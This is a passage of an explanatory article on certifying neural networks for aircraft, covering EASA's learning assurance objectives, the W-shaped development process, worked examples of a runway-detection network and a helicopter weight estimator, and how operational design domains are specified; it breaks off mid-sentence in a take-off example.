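# Learning assurance and operational design domains for safety-critical neural networks in flight

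## Why aviation software assurance does not fit a trained network

Learning assurance is the planned work a developer does to show that a component trained from data, such as a neural network, meets its requirements, handles new inputs and stays reliable under disturbance. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions, such as distances, weather and runway types, for which engineers design that component. Both ideas are central to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out what the agency expects of systems that assist or work alongside people.

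Learning assurance and operational design domains are needed because neural networks do not fit the way aviation authorities approve flight software. Authorities rely on a documented chain that links what the aircraft must do to individual lines of code. A neural network breaks that chain because its behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that nobody wrote, which are set by fitting the network to examples.

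### How engineers assure conventional airborne software

Certification starts with engineers listing the ways each aircraft function can fail and grading each failure by its worst credible effect. For large transport aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum average failure rate for each grade. Each grade also has a lettered assurance level, which determines how rigorous the developers must be, as the testing company Rapita Systems explains in its *DO-178C Guidance*.

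| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D |
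| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. According to the FAA, the figure came from a fairly rough calculation by the British regulators of Concorde in the 1960s. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. They then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions on one aircraft and gave each an equal share. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

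These rates suit hardware, which breaks at random. Software does not wear out, and a faulty line of code gives the same wrong result every time it receives the same inputs, so repeating a test adds nothing. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the prevailing standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software for this reason. They rely instead on development assurance, a rigorous process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code. Exhaustive testing is an alternative for simple devices, but a complex system has too many states to test.

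Two documents define most of this process. ARP4754, from the standards body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C, from the US body RTCA, covers software. For example, an aircraft-level requirement might be that the crew must learn before touchdown if the landing gear is still up. Systems engineers turn this into requirements for a warning system and allocate some of them to one software item, which must sound a horn if the gear is up and the height is below 500 feet. Programmers refine that into detailed requirements and write the code. Each line of code must trace to a requirement, and each requirement to code and tests.

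The developers then check whether every requirement has tests that check it (requirement coverage) and how much of the code those tests exercised (structural coverage). At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) defines as requiring each condition to independently affect the outcome of its decision. For the horn, three tests are enough: gear up and low (horn), gear up and high (no horn), and gear down and low (no horn). Comparing the first with each of the others shows that each condition affects the outcome on its own.

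Structural coverage is useful mainly because it exposes behaviour that no requirement specifies. If every requirement has been tested and some code has still not been executed, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### What a neural network is, and what its test score means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. The first layer computes weighted sums of those brightnesses and applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. The last layer produces the answer, which could be the image coordinates of the four corners of a runway.

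Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most for aviation at present, engineers collect images and label each with the right answer. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ error( f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here w stands for all the weights, f_w for the network with those weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label and n for the number of images. A training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower L, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers freeze the weights before approval.

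Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between designs, such as how many layers to use or when to stop training. They don't use the test set until the end. The sets are kept separate because a large network can come close to memorising its training images, and because a team that tries fifty designs and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set is partly selecting for luck.

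A test score predicts performance in flight only if the images are independent and identically distributed. This means that the test images and the images seen in flight must come from one fixed probability distribution, and that drawing one image must not affect which others are drawn. Both conditions are easy to violate. Consecutive video frames from one approach are nearly identical, so a thousand of them carry far less information than a thousand frames from different approaches. Images that a team gathers over one summer do not follow the same distribution as images from winter airline flights.

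Pai writes the failure probability of a frozen network in a way that makes the dependence plain:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 where the network's answer is wrong and 0 where it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability of x occurring. A frozen network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer and its mistakes are as systematic as any software bug. The randomness comes only from which image arrives. The same network, with the same weights, can therefore have a low failure rate in Madrid in July and a much higher one in Oslo in January.

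Pai expects authorities to require such a rate for trained components in addition to an assurance level, which would be new for software. His example is a camera system that warns a taxiing crew of no-entry signs. Losing the warning is a minor failure, with an allowed rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier fault-tree analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the network misses, and Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, partly because he assumes two signs on an average flight. Even for a minor failure, someone has to show that the network misses very few signs in the images it will receive in operation.

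### Finding a runway in a camera image

Conventional evidence is insufficient for a landing aid that uses a trained network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate four keypoints of a runway, such as its corners, in a picture from an approaching aircraft. The camera's position can be calculated from those points and the runway's known dimensions. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

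Suppose the requirement is to place each corner within two pixels. A programmer might write one routine to find straight edges, another to reject roads and taxiways, and a third to intersect the remaining lines. A reviewer could trace each routine back to the requirement. In the network, the final step alone has 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights, which multiply values computed by the much larger network beneath it. No weight means "reject the taxiway". The reviewer can still confirm that the multiplication code is correct and trace it to a requirement, but the code would be the same if the network had learned to detect something else. Valentin and colleagues judge that it is not yet possible to explain fully how a deep network reaches each of its decisions.

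Structural coverage is even less useful for a trained network, because the code is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, and every image passes through all of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The same test would give the same result if all the trained weights were replaced with random numbers. The measure no longer exposes unrequested behaviour, because that behaviour is not in the code.

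The remaining evidence is the test score, which can understate the failure rate if the test set omits conditions that occur in flight. A network might err on 0.1% of a test set of 10,000 runway pictures, none of them with snow. If 2% of real approaches end at a snow-covered runway and the network fails on all of these, its true failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1, or about 2.1%, some twenty times the measured rate. In Pai's formula, the test set gave snow a probability of zero, so the errors on snow dropped out of the sum. A larger test set from the same source would measure the error rate without snow more precisely, but would still miss the failures on snow.

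A snowy runway is an out-of-distribution input for this network, meaning that it is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. This depends on the data, not the specification. If the written ODD includes snow but the collected images contain none, a snowy runway is inside the ODD but still out of distribution.

Subtler differences than snow can also matter. Valentin and colleagues used pictures from two simulators and two satellite image sources, each with its own look. A network could learn to rely on a simulator's colour grading, which would help it score well on held-out pictures from that simulator but would be absent in a real cockpit. The researchers note that test results alone do not readily distinguish such a network from one that has learned the geometry of runways.

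Testing has never been sufficient for conventional software either, and DO-178C states explicitly that tests cannot show the absence of errors. In hand-written code, reviews and traceability cover much of what tests miss. Most of that support is unavailable for a trained network, so assurance has to rely on the test score for more than testing was meant to show.

### The gaps the industry listed

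The industry reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. In April 2021 the committee published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (AIR6988 and ER-022), which compares the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers build machine learning. The document is a gap analysis that lists the problems a future standard must solve but does not solve them.

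The committee later reduced the gaps to three contrasts in the slides of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). First, conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people write down as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. Second, people design conventional software for other people to read and audit, but nobody can directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Third, source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design that a training program produces does not.

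Bezzecchi and colleagues report further concerns from the statement. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional verification is poor at predicting or detecting. Designers and pilots may be unable to interpret what a model does. It is also unclear how to fit the probabilistic measures that describe a model into safety analyses of the deterministic systems around it. The committee takes both a deterministic and a probabilistic view. In the 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds.

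How poorly the old standards fit a trained network depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews DO-178C and ARP4754 objective by objective and finds that a developer can meet every objective that applies to a Level D system by standard methods, provided that the network learns from labelled data and stays frozen in service. At Level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from source code to detailed requirements, the two demands that a network cannot sensibly meet. ARP4754's system-level objectives treat the system as a black box, so they apply whatever technology is inside. The misfit therefore lies in the software objectives and grows with the severity of the failure.

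The ED-324/ARP6983 standard should close the gaps. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Learning assurance shifts the focus of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. EASA wants evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs adequately on operational data it has never seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. It organizes this work in a W-shaped development process. Because covering the code shows so little about a trained network, tests are designed to cover the ODD instead. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) also describes this shift. If the ODD lists snow-covered runways, a data set without snow is clearly incomplete, however good the test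 score. The ODD does not help to find gaps in the data for conditions that nobody thought to list. EASA cautions that current technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives, and it will at first accept no network at Levels A and B.

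## The learning assurance process, from requirements to the installed model

EASA's definition of learning assurance has two parts. First, as in development assurance, developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Second, they must show that the resulting model meets its requirements for performance, generalisation and robustness. A model generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on those used to develop it, and it is robust if it still behaves acceptably on disturbed, rare or adverse inputs. The second part is new, and it is needed because a team can follow its process correctly and still produce a network that fails on new images.

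EASA developed the idea in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software and so had a commercial interest in a workable route to approval. Both studies are titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, or CoDANN. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing guidance system as its example and produced the W-shaped process. EASA described the report on it as a first major step in defining learning assurance. That study mostly discussed generalisation in theory, separately from the computers on which a network learns and later runs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second study, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered those computers, explainability and safety assessment. Its example was a system that detects other aircraft.

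Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left arm, code at the bottom, and tests up the right arm. Each level of tests checks the requirements opposite it. Development of a trained component reaches the bottom twice, once when engineers train the model and again when they convert it into software or hardware for the aircraft. The W therefore joins two Vs, one running from data to a verified trained model and the other from that model to a verified installed one. The W applies to the ML constituent, a bounded group of software and hardware that contains one or more trained models and the processing before and after them. The other parts of the system follow an ordinary V in parallel.

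EASA sets 46 numbered objectives for learning assurance in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which gives guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications. The objectives fall into four series: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

| Step | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | System requirements, safety assessment, operational domain | Learning assurance plan; reviewed requirements for the constituent, its ODD and its data | DA-01 to DA-09 |
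| Data management | ODD, data quality requirements | Labelled and traceable training, validation and test sets | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Learning management | Constituent requirements, data sets | Model architecture, metrics and acceptable levels, generalisation bounds | LM-01 to LM-04 |
| Training | Training and validation sets | Training curves, validation results, evidence of reproducibility | LM-05 to LM-07 |
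| Verification of the trained model | Trained model, test set | Measured performance, stability and robustness; final model description | LM-08 to LM-15 |
| Implementation | Model description, limits of the aircraft's computer | Converted model, built as software or hardware | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
| Verification of the installed model | Installed model, test set, list of properties to preserve | Evidence that the properties survived | IMP-06 to IMP-11 |
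| Final check | Everything above | Confirmation that the ODD, data and tests are adequate and that the constituent meets its requirements | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12, DA-10 |

### Requirements and data for a landing system

EASA reused the visual landing guidance system from the first study as a use case in its concept paper. Suppose its network must place each corner of a runway within two pixels, the tolerance from the runway study by Valentin and colleagues. The applicant, the company seeking approval, starts with a plan (DA-01) and then writes requirements for the constituent (DA-02). These cover safety, security, function, interfaces and operation. The operational requirements include detecting when conditions leave the ODD or inputs are out of distribution, and recording data.

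The applicant next defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to the operational domain of the whole system (DA-03). For a camera, these can include blur from vibration, which would not be a parameter for the aircraft as a whole. Data quality requirements follow (DA-04), including those for the resolution and origin of the pictures and the accuracy of the labels. Label accuracy limits what any later test can show. If annotators mark corners only to within two pixels, no test against their labels can establish that the network is accurate to two pixels.

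Some requirements emerge only during development. For example, the team might discover that the network is unreliable when the runway is less than eight pixels wide, and add a rule that it must give no guidance at that range. This rule doesn't come from the aircraft-level requirements, and it makes guidance start later in the approach. The applicant therefore has to pass such derived requirements back to the system and safety engineers and document their effect (DA-08 and DA-09).

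Data management turns the requirements into training, validation and test sets. The applicant identifies sources and collects pictures according to the ODD (DM-01), checks the labels (DM-02), and defines and documents every cleaning and preparation step (DM-03 and DM-04). DM-05, on hand-designed input features, often does not apply to vision networks, which learn their own features from pixels. The applicant then splits the data into the three sets (DM-06).

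DM-07 covers verifying the data, including its completeness and representativeness. EASA also warns of errors that ordinary handling introduces: using a different camera in development than in service, taking pictures from a single source, and removing presumed outliers. An engineer could easily delete a picture full of glare as faulty, although pilots sometimes land facing a low sun. Each operation on the data must be reproducible, so that a reviewer can find such a deletion.

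For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that shares no data point with the training and validation sets. Taken literally, this is a weak condition for video, because two nearly identical consecutive frames count as different data points. For a landing system, splitting the images by flight or by airport would make the test set more independent. EASA also prefers real test data, with synthetic images for conditions in which real ones are hard to collect.

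### Training the network and testing it

Before training starts, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and records the choices that shape the result (LM-02), including the cost function, how the weights are initialised, and the acceptable levels of accuracy, stability and robustness. The applicant must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service. If the applicant relies on the training software and hardware for part of the evidence, they must qualify that environment accordingly (LM-03). LM-04 also requires quantified generalisation bounds.

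The training records include curves of loss and error over time and the results on the validation set (LM-05). Under LM-07, the applicant also has to weigh bias against variance. Bias is the error that remains because a type of model is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the result depends on the particular training pictures. A small network might never learn to tell runways from taxiways, while a very large one might give noticeably different runway corners each time it was trained on slightly different pictures.

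After training, the score on the test set goes back to the safety assessment (LM-09), and tests based on the requirements check the rest of the specified behaviour (LM-10). Two further objectives concern stability. For LM-11, the landing team would vary the training, for example by replacing some pictures, corrupting some labels or changing the random starting weights, and measure how much the resulting networks differ. For LM-12, it would keep one trained network and add realistic sensor noise to its inputs, across the whole ODD.

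To show robustness (LM-13), the applicant needs harder cases. EASA lists edge cases inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution cases, and adversarial cases, which are constructed to disrupt the network without reference to any requirement. It considers formal methods promising here but so far limited to local evaluations around individual inputs. After checking the generalisation bounds against the test set (LM-14), the applicant describes the final model (LM-15), which the implementation team then has to reproduce.

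### How a failed test can invalidate the test set

If the network fails, the team can correct or enlarge the data and train again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one.

Part of the reason is that a network can pass by luck. Suppose the landing network is allowed to misplace a corner in at most 1% of pictures, and the test set has 1,000 pictures. A network with a true error rate of 1.5% makes 15 errors on average, but about 12% of the time it makes ten or fewer and passes. If the team tests ten such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same pictures, which lowers that figure, but a pass on the tenth attempt is still much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

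Targeted repairs also raise the test score by more than they improve performance in flight. Suppose most failures are on wet runways at dusk, so the team collects more pictures of those conditions and retrains. The network probably improves. But the test set was useful as a sample of weaknesses the team did not know about, and by fixing the ones in the sample, the team has in effect used it as a second validation set. Equally serious weaknesses that happened not to appear in the 1,000 test pictures remain.

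Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the generalisation guarantees no longer hold. They also correct the wording of the first CoDANN report, which could be read to mean that the test set is part of the training and validation cycle. For a landing system, a fresh test set may require new flights to new airports, which is a practical reason to exhaust the validation set first.

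### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers that aircraft don't carry, so the model has to change before it can run in flight. Each change could alter its behaviour. EASA asks the applicant to write requirements for moving the model onto the aircraft (IMP-01), including memory, worst-case execution time and how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's.

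The team first converts the model by freezing the weights, removing the parts of the program needed only for training, and often translating the model into another file format. None of these steps should affect the model's outputs, but the applicant has to identify each step, confirm that it has no effect, and record the tools used (IMP-04).

Optimisation makes the model smaller or faster. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each gets 8 bits, the available values are about 0.008 (2/255) apart, so rounding shifts a weight by up to 0.004. The final step of Valentin and colleagues' runway network adds up 384 products for each output. With inputs of size 1, the rounding errors could in the worst case add up to 384 × 0.004, or about 1.5. If the errors were random, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.04.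 Tests on ordinary pictures will nearly always show errors close to the typical one, so they provide little information about the worst case.

EASA addresses optimisation in both the learning and implementation phases. Pruning and quantisation that may change the model's behaviour belong to the learning phase (LM-06), so that the altered model goes through the verification described above. During implementation, the applicant may still choose a number format or a faster way of computing the same sums, if the outputs stay within the tolerance. If they do not, the team returns to the learning phase.

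A further difficulty is that identical weights can give slightly different answers on different processors. Vision networks need so many multiplications that developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of them in parallel. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of additions, which may differ between the training computer and the processor that runs the installed model. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

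Timing is harder still because parallel tasks on a GPU compete for memory and other shared parts, so one task can delay another. EASA mentions very complex interference and pipelines that may not be deterministic, and concludes that GPUs need their own guidance, though its existing hardware guidance covers custom chips and programmable logic. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) has an appendix, added in January 2024, that examines whether GPUs could comply with the European guidance on airborne hardware (AMC 20-152A) and multicore processors (AMC 20-193). The report's first public version omitted the appendix for confidentiality reasons, but Daedalean later published it.

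Once the team has built the software or hardware under the conventional standards (IMP-05), it has to show that the installed model still has the properties of the trained one (IMP-06). If y is the true position of a corner, then for any picture x:

error of installed model ≤ error of trained model + |f_installed(x) − f_trained(x)|

If the trained network has an error of at most 1.8 pixels on a picture, and conversion changed its answer on that picture by at most 0.1 pixels, the installed network has an error of at most 1.9 pixels. Measuring the change supports this conclusion only for the pictures measured. To extend it to every picture in the ODD, the team needs a proof that limits the change for all of them. EASA expects that formal methods or something similar will be necessary for IMP-06.

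The applicant also examines differences between the two computers (IMP-07) and repeats the test-set evaluation (IMP-08) and the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10). The applicant then runs requirements-based tests (IMP-11) on the aircraft's computer, and again with the real camera and neighbouring systems connected.

In the final check, the applicant reviews the whole W. The applicant reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test set covers it (DM-08), then confirms that verification is complete (LM-16 and IMP-12). Tests must cover every pair of ODD parameters. With ten parameters, each divided into four bands, there are over a million possible combinations but only 720 pairs of bands, and a single picture covers 45 of them. This makes pairwise coverage practical, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as snow, low sun and a narrow runway. The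 applicant then uses conventional methods to verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system (DA-10).

### A network that estimates helicopter weight

Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so crews add up the empty weight, fuel, people and cargo, and the total is deliberately pessimistic. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight during take-off, and follows it through the second V in detail. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, trained the network on data from Airbus's in-service fleet and assumed assurance level C.

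The input is a table of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. The model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Nobody can write a formula for the helicopter's correct weight given an input, so the researchers wrote statistical requirements. The average error had to stay below 3% of maximum take-off weight, and the estimates had to explain more than 80% of the variation in true weight. On the test set, the network achieved 1.9% and 84.9%. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 kg, an average error of 1.9% is 95 kg.

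The team also required 99% confidence that the figures for all data in the ODD would lie within 5% of the test figures. It checked this by bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 new samples from the test errors with replacement and measuring how much the averages varied. The average error stayed below 2%. A separate formula gave a minimum of 1,811 test samples, and the team had 2,110.

This is good evidence about take-offs like those in the test set, but weaker evidence about the whole ODD, because resampling the test set cannot produce kinds of take-off it does not contain. An average also does not limit the error at a single take-off, which matters if the estimate is to trigger an alert.

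To make the model suitable for flight software, the researchers changed its design. A standard LSTM uses exponential functions, which are slow to compute, and their version also had internal values with no upper limit, which could overflow. They replaced these functions with a clamp, which leaves any number between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves anything outside to the nearer end. The internal state c then follows this rule at each step t:

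c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

Because f_t, i_t and c̃_t all lie between 0 and 1, and c starts at 0, each step can add at most 1, and the state cannot exceed 25 after 25 steps. The researchers calculated such ranges automatically with interval bound propagation, a formal method that passes whole ranges of inputs through the network instead of single values. The calculation shows that no number in the network overflows its format, but not that the estimated weight is right. The clamp also changes what the network computes, and the team notes that the network may need further training to recover its accuracy, which under EASA's scheme means returning to the learning phase.

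Valot and colleagues store the network's weights separately from the code so that they can retrain the model without changing the software. The code must therefore be safe with future weights too. To ensure this, they limit the total size of the weights in each matrix to its value before training, and check every new set against that limit. A checksum at power-on confirms that the stored weights are intact.

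The team set the tolerance to zero when comparing the installed model with the trained one, so their outputs had to match bit for bit for every input in the test set. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format on two conventional avionics processors, and eight passed. The ninth failed because it used fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the computer rounds the product first, and 0.0088 if it does not. The fused result is more accurate, but it differs from what the team had tested. A compiler setting that disables the instruction restored the exact match.

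Because the outputs are identical on the test set, the accuracy figures carry over without a new argument. For other inputs, the team relies on a reviewed design and a qualified code generator. Its evidence on numerical stability has a similar gap. Tiny changes must not move the output by more than a thousandth of its range for any input, but the team checked this only statistically, on sampled inputs.

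The case shows that existing tools can preserve a small network exactly on familiar hardware. The network also had to run in under a millisecond. The researchers report that this was not difficult, but they measured running times and left the worst-case time to a full development programme. A landing system that processes camera images on a GPU would face most of the problems that this estimator avoids.

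### The industry draft and EASA's next issue

The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE International, uses the same W and the same idea of a constituent. A constituent can contain several items, meaning separately assured pieces of software or hardware, or it can be one part of a single item. In both cases it marks the point where conventional system development hands over to the machine learning process. The draft's objectives vary with the severity of failure, and developers cannot use the draft if the safety assessment requires more than Level C.

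The draft is narrower than EASA's paper. It covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment and leaves out human factors and information security, both of which EASA includes. In its slides, the committee treats graphics processors as hardware subject to random failure, like sensors and memory, while EASA sees a need for special guidance for them.

The software standard, DO-178C, starts from high-level requirements. Valot and colleagues, who worked from the draft, could not tell how these should relate to the requirements for the constituent, so they treated the two as the same. Their system also includes a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs that uses unsupervised learning, meaning it learns from unlabelled data. The draft excludes unsupervised learning, and in Issue 02 EASA at first restricts it to Level D. If the monitor had to meet Level C, like the estimator it protects,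 neither document would cover it.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment in June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. A reinforcement learning model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from scores given to its actions, so there may be no labelled data set to check. Symbolic AI reasons from an explicit store of facts and rules, so it may involve no training.

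According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters, EASA keeps the W but widens its first V to cover data, scenarios and knowledge. Completeness and representativeness then apply to whichever of these were used to develop the system. For a landing controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, the team would presumably have to show that its scenarios covered the winds, starting positions and runways in the ODD. Symbolic systems have a parallel process, logic- and knowledge-based assurance, in which the knowledge base takes the place of the training data. The ML constituent is accordingly renamed the "AI constituent". The industry committee is further behind on reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps by June 2027.

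### Do the objectives come with methods?

EASA attaches at least one "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept, to 32 of the 46 objectives in the four series. The common objection that the process tells applicants what to show but not how to show it is therefore too strong as a general claim. Objectives without methods are also normal in aviation. DO-178C works through objectives too, and leaving the choice of method open helps when techniques change quickly.

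These 32 entries vary greatly in quality. Many are easy to act on, such as keeping training curves, comparing mathematical libraries or covering all pairs of ODD parameters. For defining the ODD, however, EASA refers applicants to industry standards, and the main one is still a draft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same collision-avoidance application, so teams working towards the same objective evidently reach different answers.

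EASA expects MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, to provide refinements for five objectives: DM-07 on data verification, LM-04 and LM-14 on generalisation bounds, and LM-13 and IMP-10 on robustness. These objectives cover most of what distinguishes learning assurance from ordinary development assurance. EASA (2026) has since called the project's topics central to making AI assurance practicable, and acknowledges that its concept papers left several areas where researchers still had to find workable means of compliance. The objection is therefore largely right about generalisation and robustness.

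For LM-08, EASA measures bias as the average error on the training data and variance as the statistical spread of that error. This method is precise, but it can miss the high variance it is meant to detect. A network that had memorised every training picture would score almost zero on both measures, although memorising is the typical sign of high variance. Later evaluation on the test set should expose such a network.

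The process also does not set how well a model must perform. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they depend on the use. Valot and colleagues chose 3% average error, 80% explained variation and 99% confidence, but did not derive these figures from an allowed failure rate. Another team could choose looser limits for the same function and produce equally complete evidence. The authority would then have to judge from the safety assessment whether those limits were acceptable.

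## Specifying the operational design domain

Developers choose a trained component's data, tests and in-flight checks to match its ODD, so a mistake in the ODD affects all three. EASA therefore regards a correct and complete ODD definition as a prerequisite for good data sets. Defining the ODD is hard because it requires deciding which features of the world can affect a neural network.

### From self-driving cars to aircraft

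The concept of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. An automated driving system might work only on dry motorways in daylight, and its makers needed a standard way to state such limits. SAE International included the ODD in J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation. In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of the conditions an ODD might include. ISO 34503 followed in 2023 with a standard language for describing ODDs. It sorts the conditions into three main groups, which are scenery (fixed things such as roads), environment (such as weather) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

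Road engineers typically turn an ODD into scenarios. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving on a rainy night, which limits the time to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and requires some rain and cloud. The scenario is a series of snapshots in time, each with a definite value for every parameter.

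In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) took a different approach for aviation, starting from data. They first define the parameters, then sort every data point that the component could meet in service. Their work feeds into the draft ED-324/ARP6983 standard. They give four reasons for not applying the road guidance directly: authorities regulate aircraft and cars differently, any new standard must be compatible with aviation regulations, aviation demands stricter assurance, and the result has to fit existing practice in safety assessment and system development.

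These reasons are institutional and don't show that scenarios work badly. A stronger argument comes from how networks learn. A scenario makes a good test case, but a team collecting 50,000 training pictures also needs to know which ranges the pictures should cover and in what proportions.

Aviation has kept much of the road practice. EASA wants applicants to provide a concept of operations, which explains who will use the system and how, and which describes operational scenarios, including ones in which the system is degraded. The main change is in vocabulary. For road vehicles, the ODD describes the operating conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls conditions at that level the operational domain (OD) and uses "ODD" only for the ML constituent.

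### From the aircraft's conditions to the network's

Aircraft designers have long recorded the conditions in which a product must work, but EASA considers this practice too informal for machine learning and too coarse for choosing data. Kaakai and colleagues describe the remedy as allocation. Engineers pass the relevant portion of the OD down to the subsystem, then to the ML constituent and finally to each model inside it, adding detail at each level, as they do with requirements.

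The parameters fall into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft and include temperature, wind, ice and dust, as well as brightness, contrast and blur for an optical sensor. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's state, such as its altitude, pitch and roll angles, and Mach number. System health parameters cover wear and failures, for example whether the component must keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

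Each parameter needs a range and, where relevant, a distribution. Ranges alone describe a box, and real conditions seldom fill one, so EASA also asks for the dependencies between parameters. In general form:

ODD = { x : aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for every parameter k, and gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every dependency j }

Suppose a landing camera should work at distances of 0.5 to 5 km and in visibility of 1 to 10 km. Together, these ranges include a runway 5 km away in 1 km visibility, which the camera could not see. The dependency "distance − visibility ≤ 0" removes such cases.

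Some parameters appear only at the constituent level. The OD might allow fog down to a stated visibility, but the network receives pixels, in which fog shows up as low contrast. The ODD therefore needs a range for contrast, and often for brightness and blur. For a network that processes sound, EASA mentions the microphone's sensitivity and directionality.

An ODD is often narrower than the OD. EASA lets the applicant restrict it to the conditions in which the model meets its requirements, for example by setting stricter weather limits than the surrounding system has. The aircraft may still fly in the excluded weather, so another part of the system has to detect those conditions and take over. In exceptional cases, a parameter's range may be wider in the ODD than in the OD, to improve the model's performance. For example, a team might train on runways up to 6 km away, although the system uses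 the network only within 5 km, so that the 5 km cases lie inside the range of the training data instead of at its limit.

### A take-off example and seven categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their categories with a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. They allocate the take-off part of it to an ML constituent with these limits:

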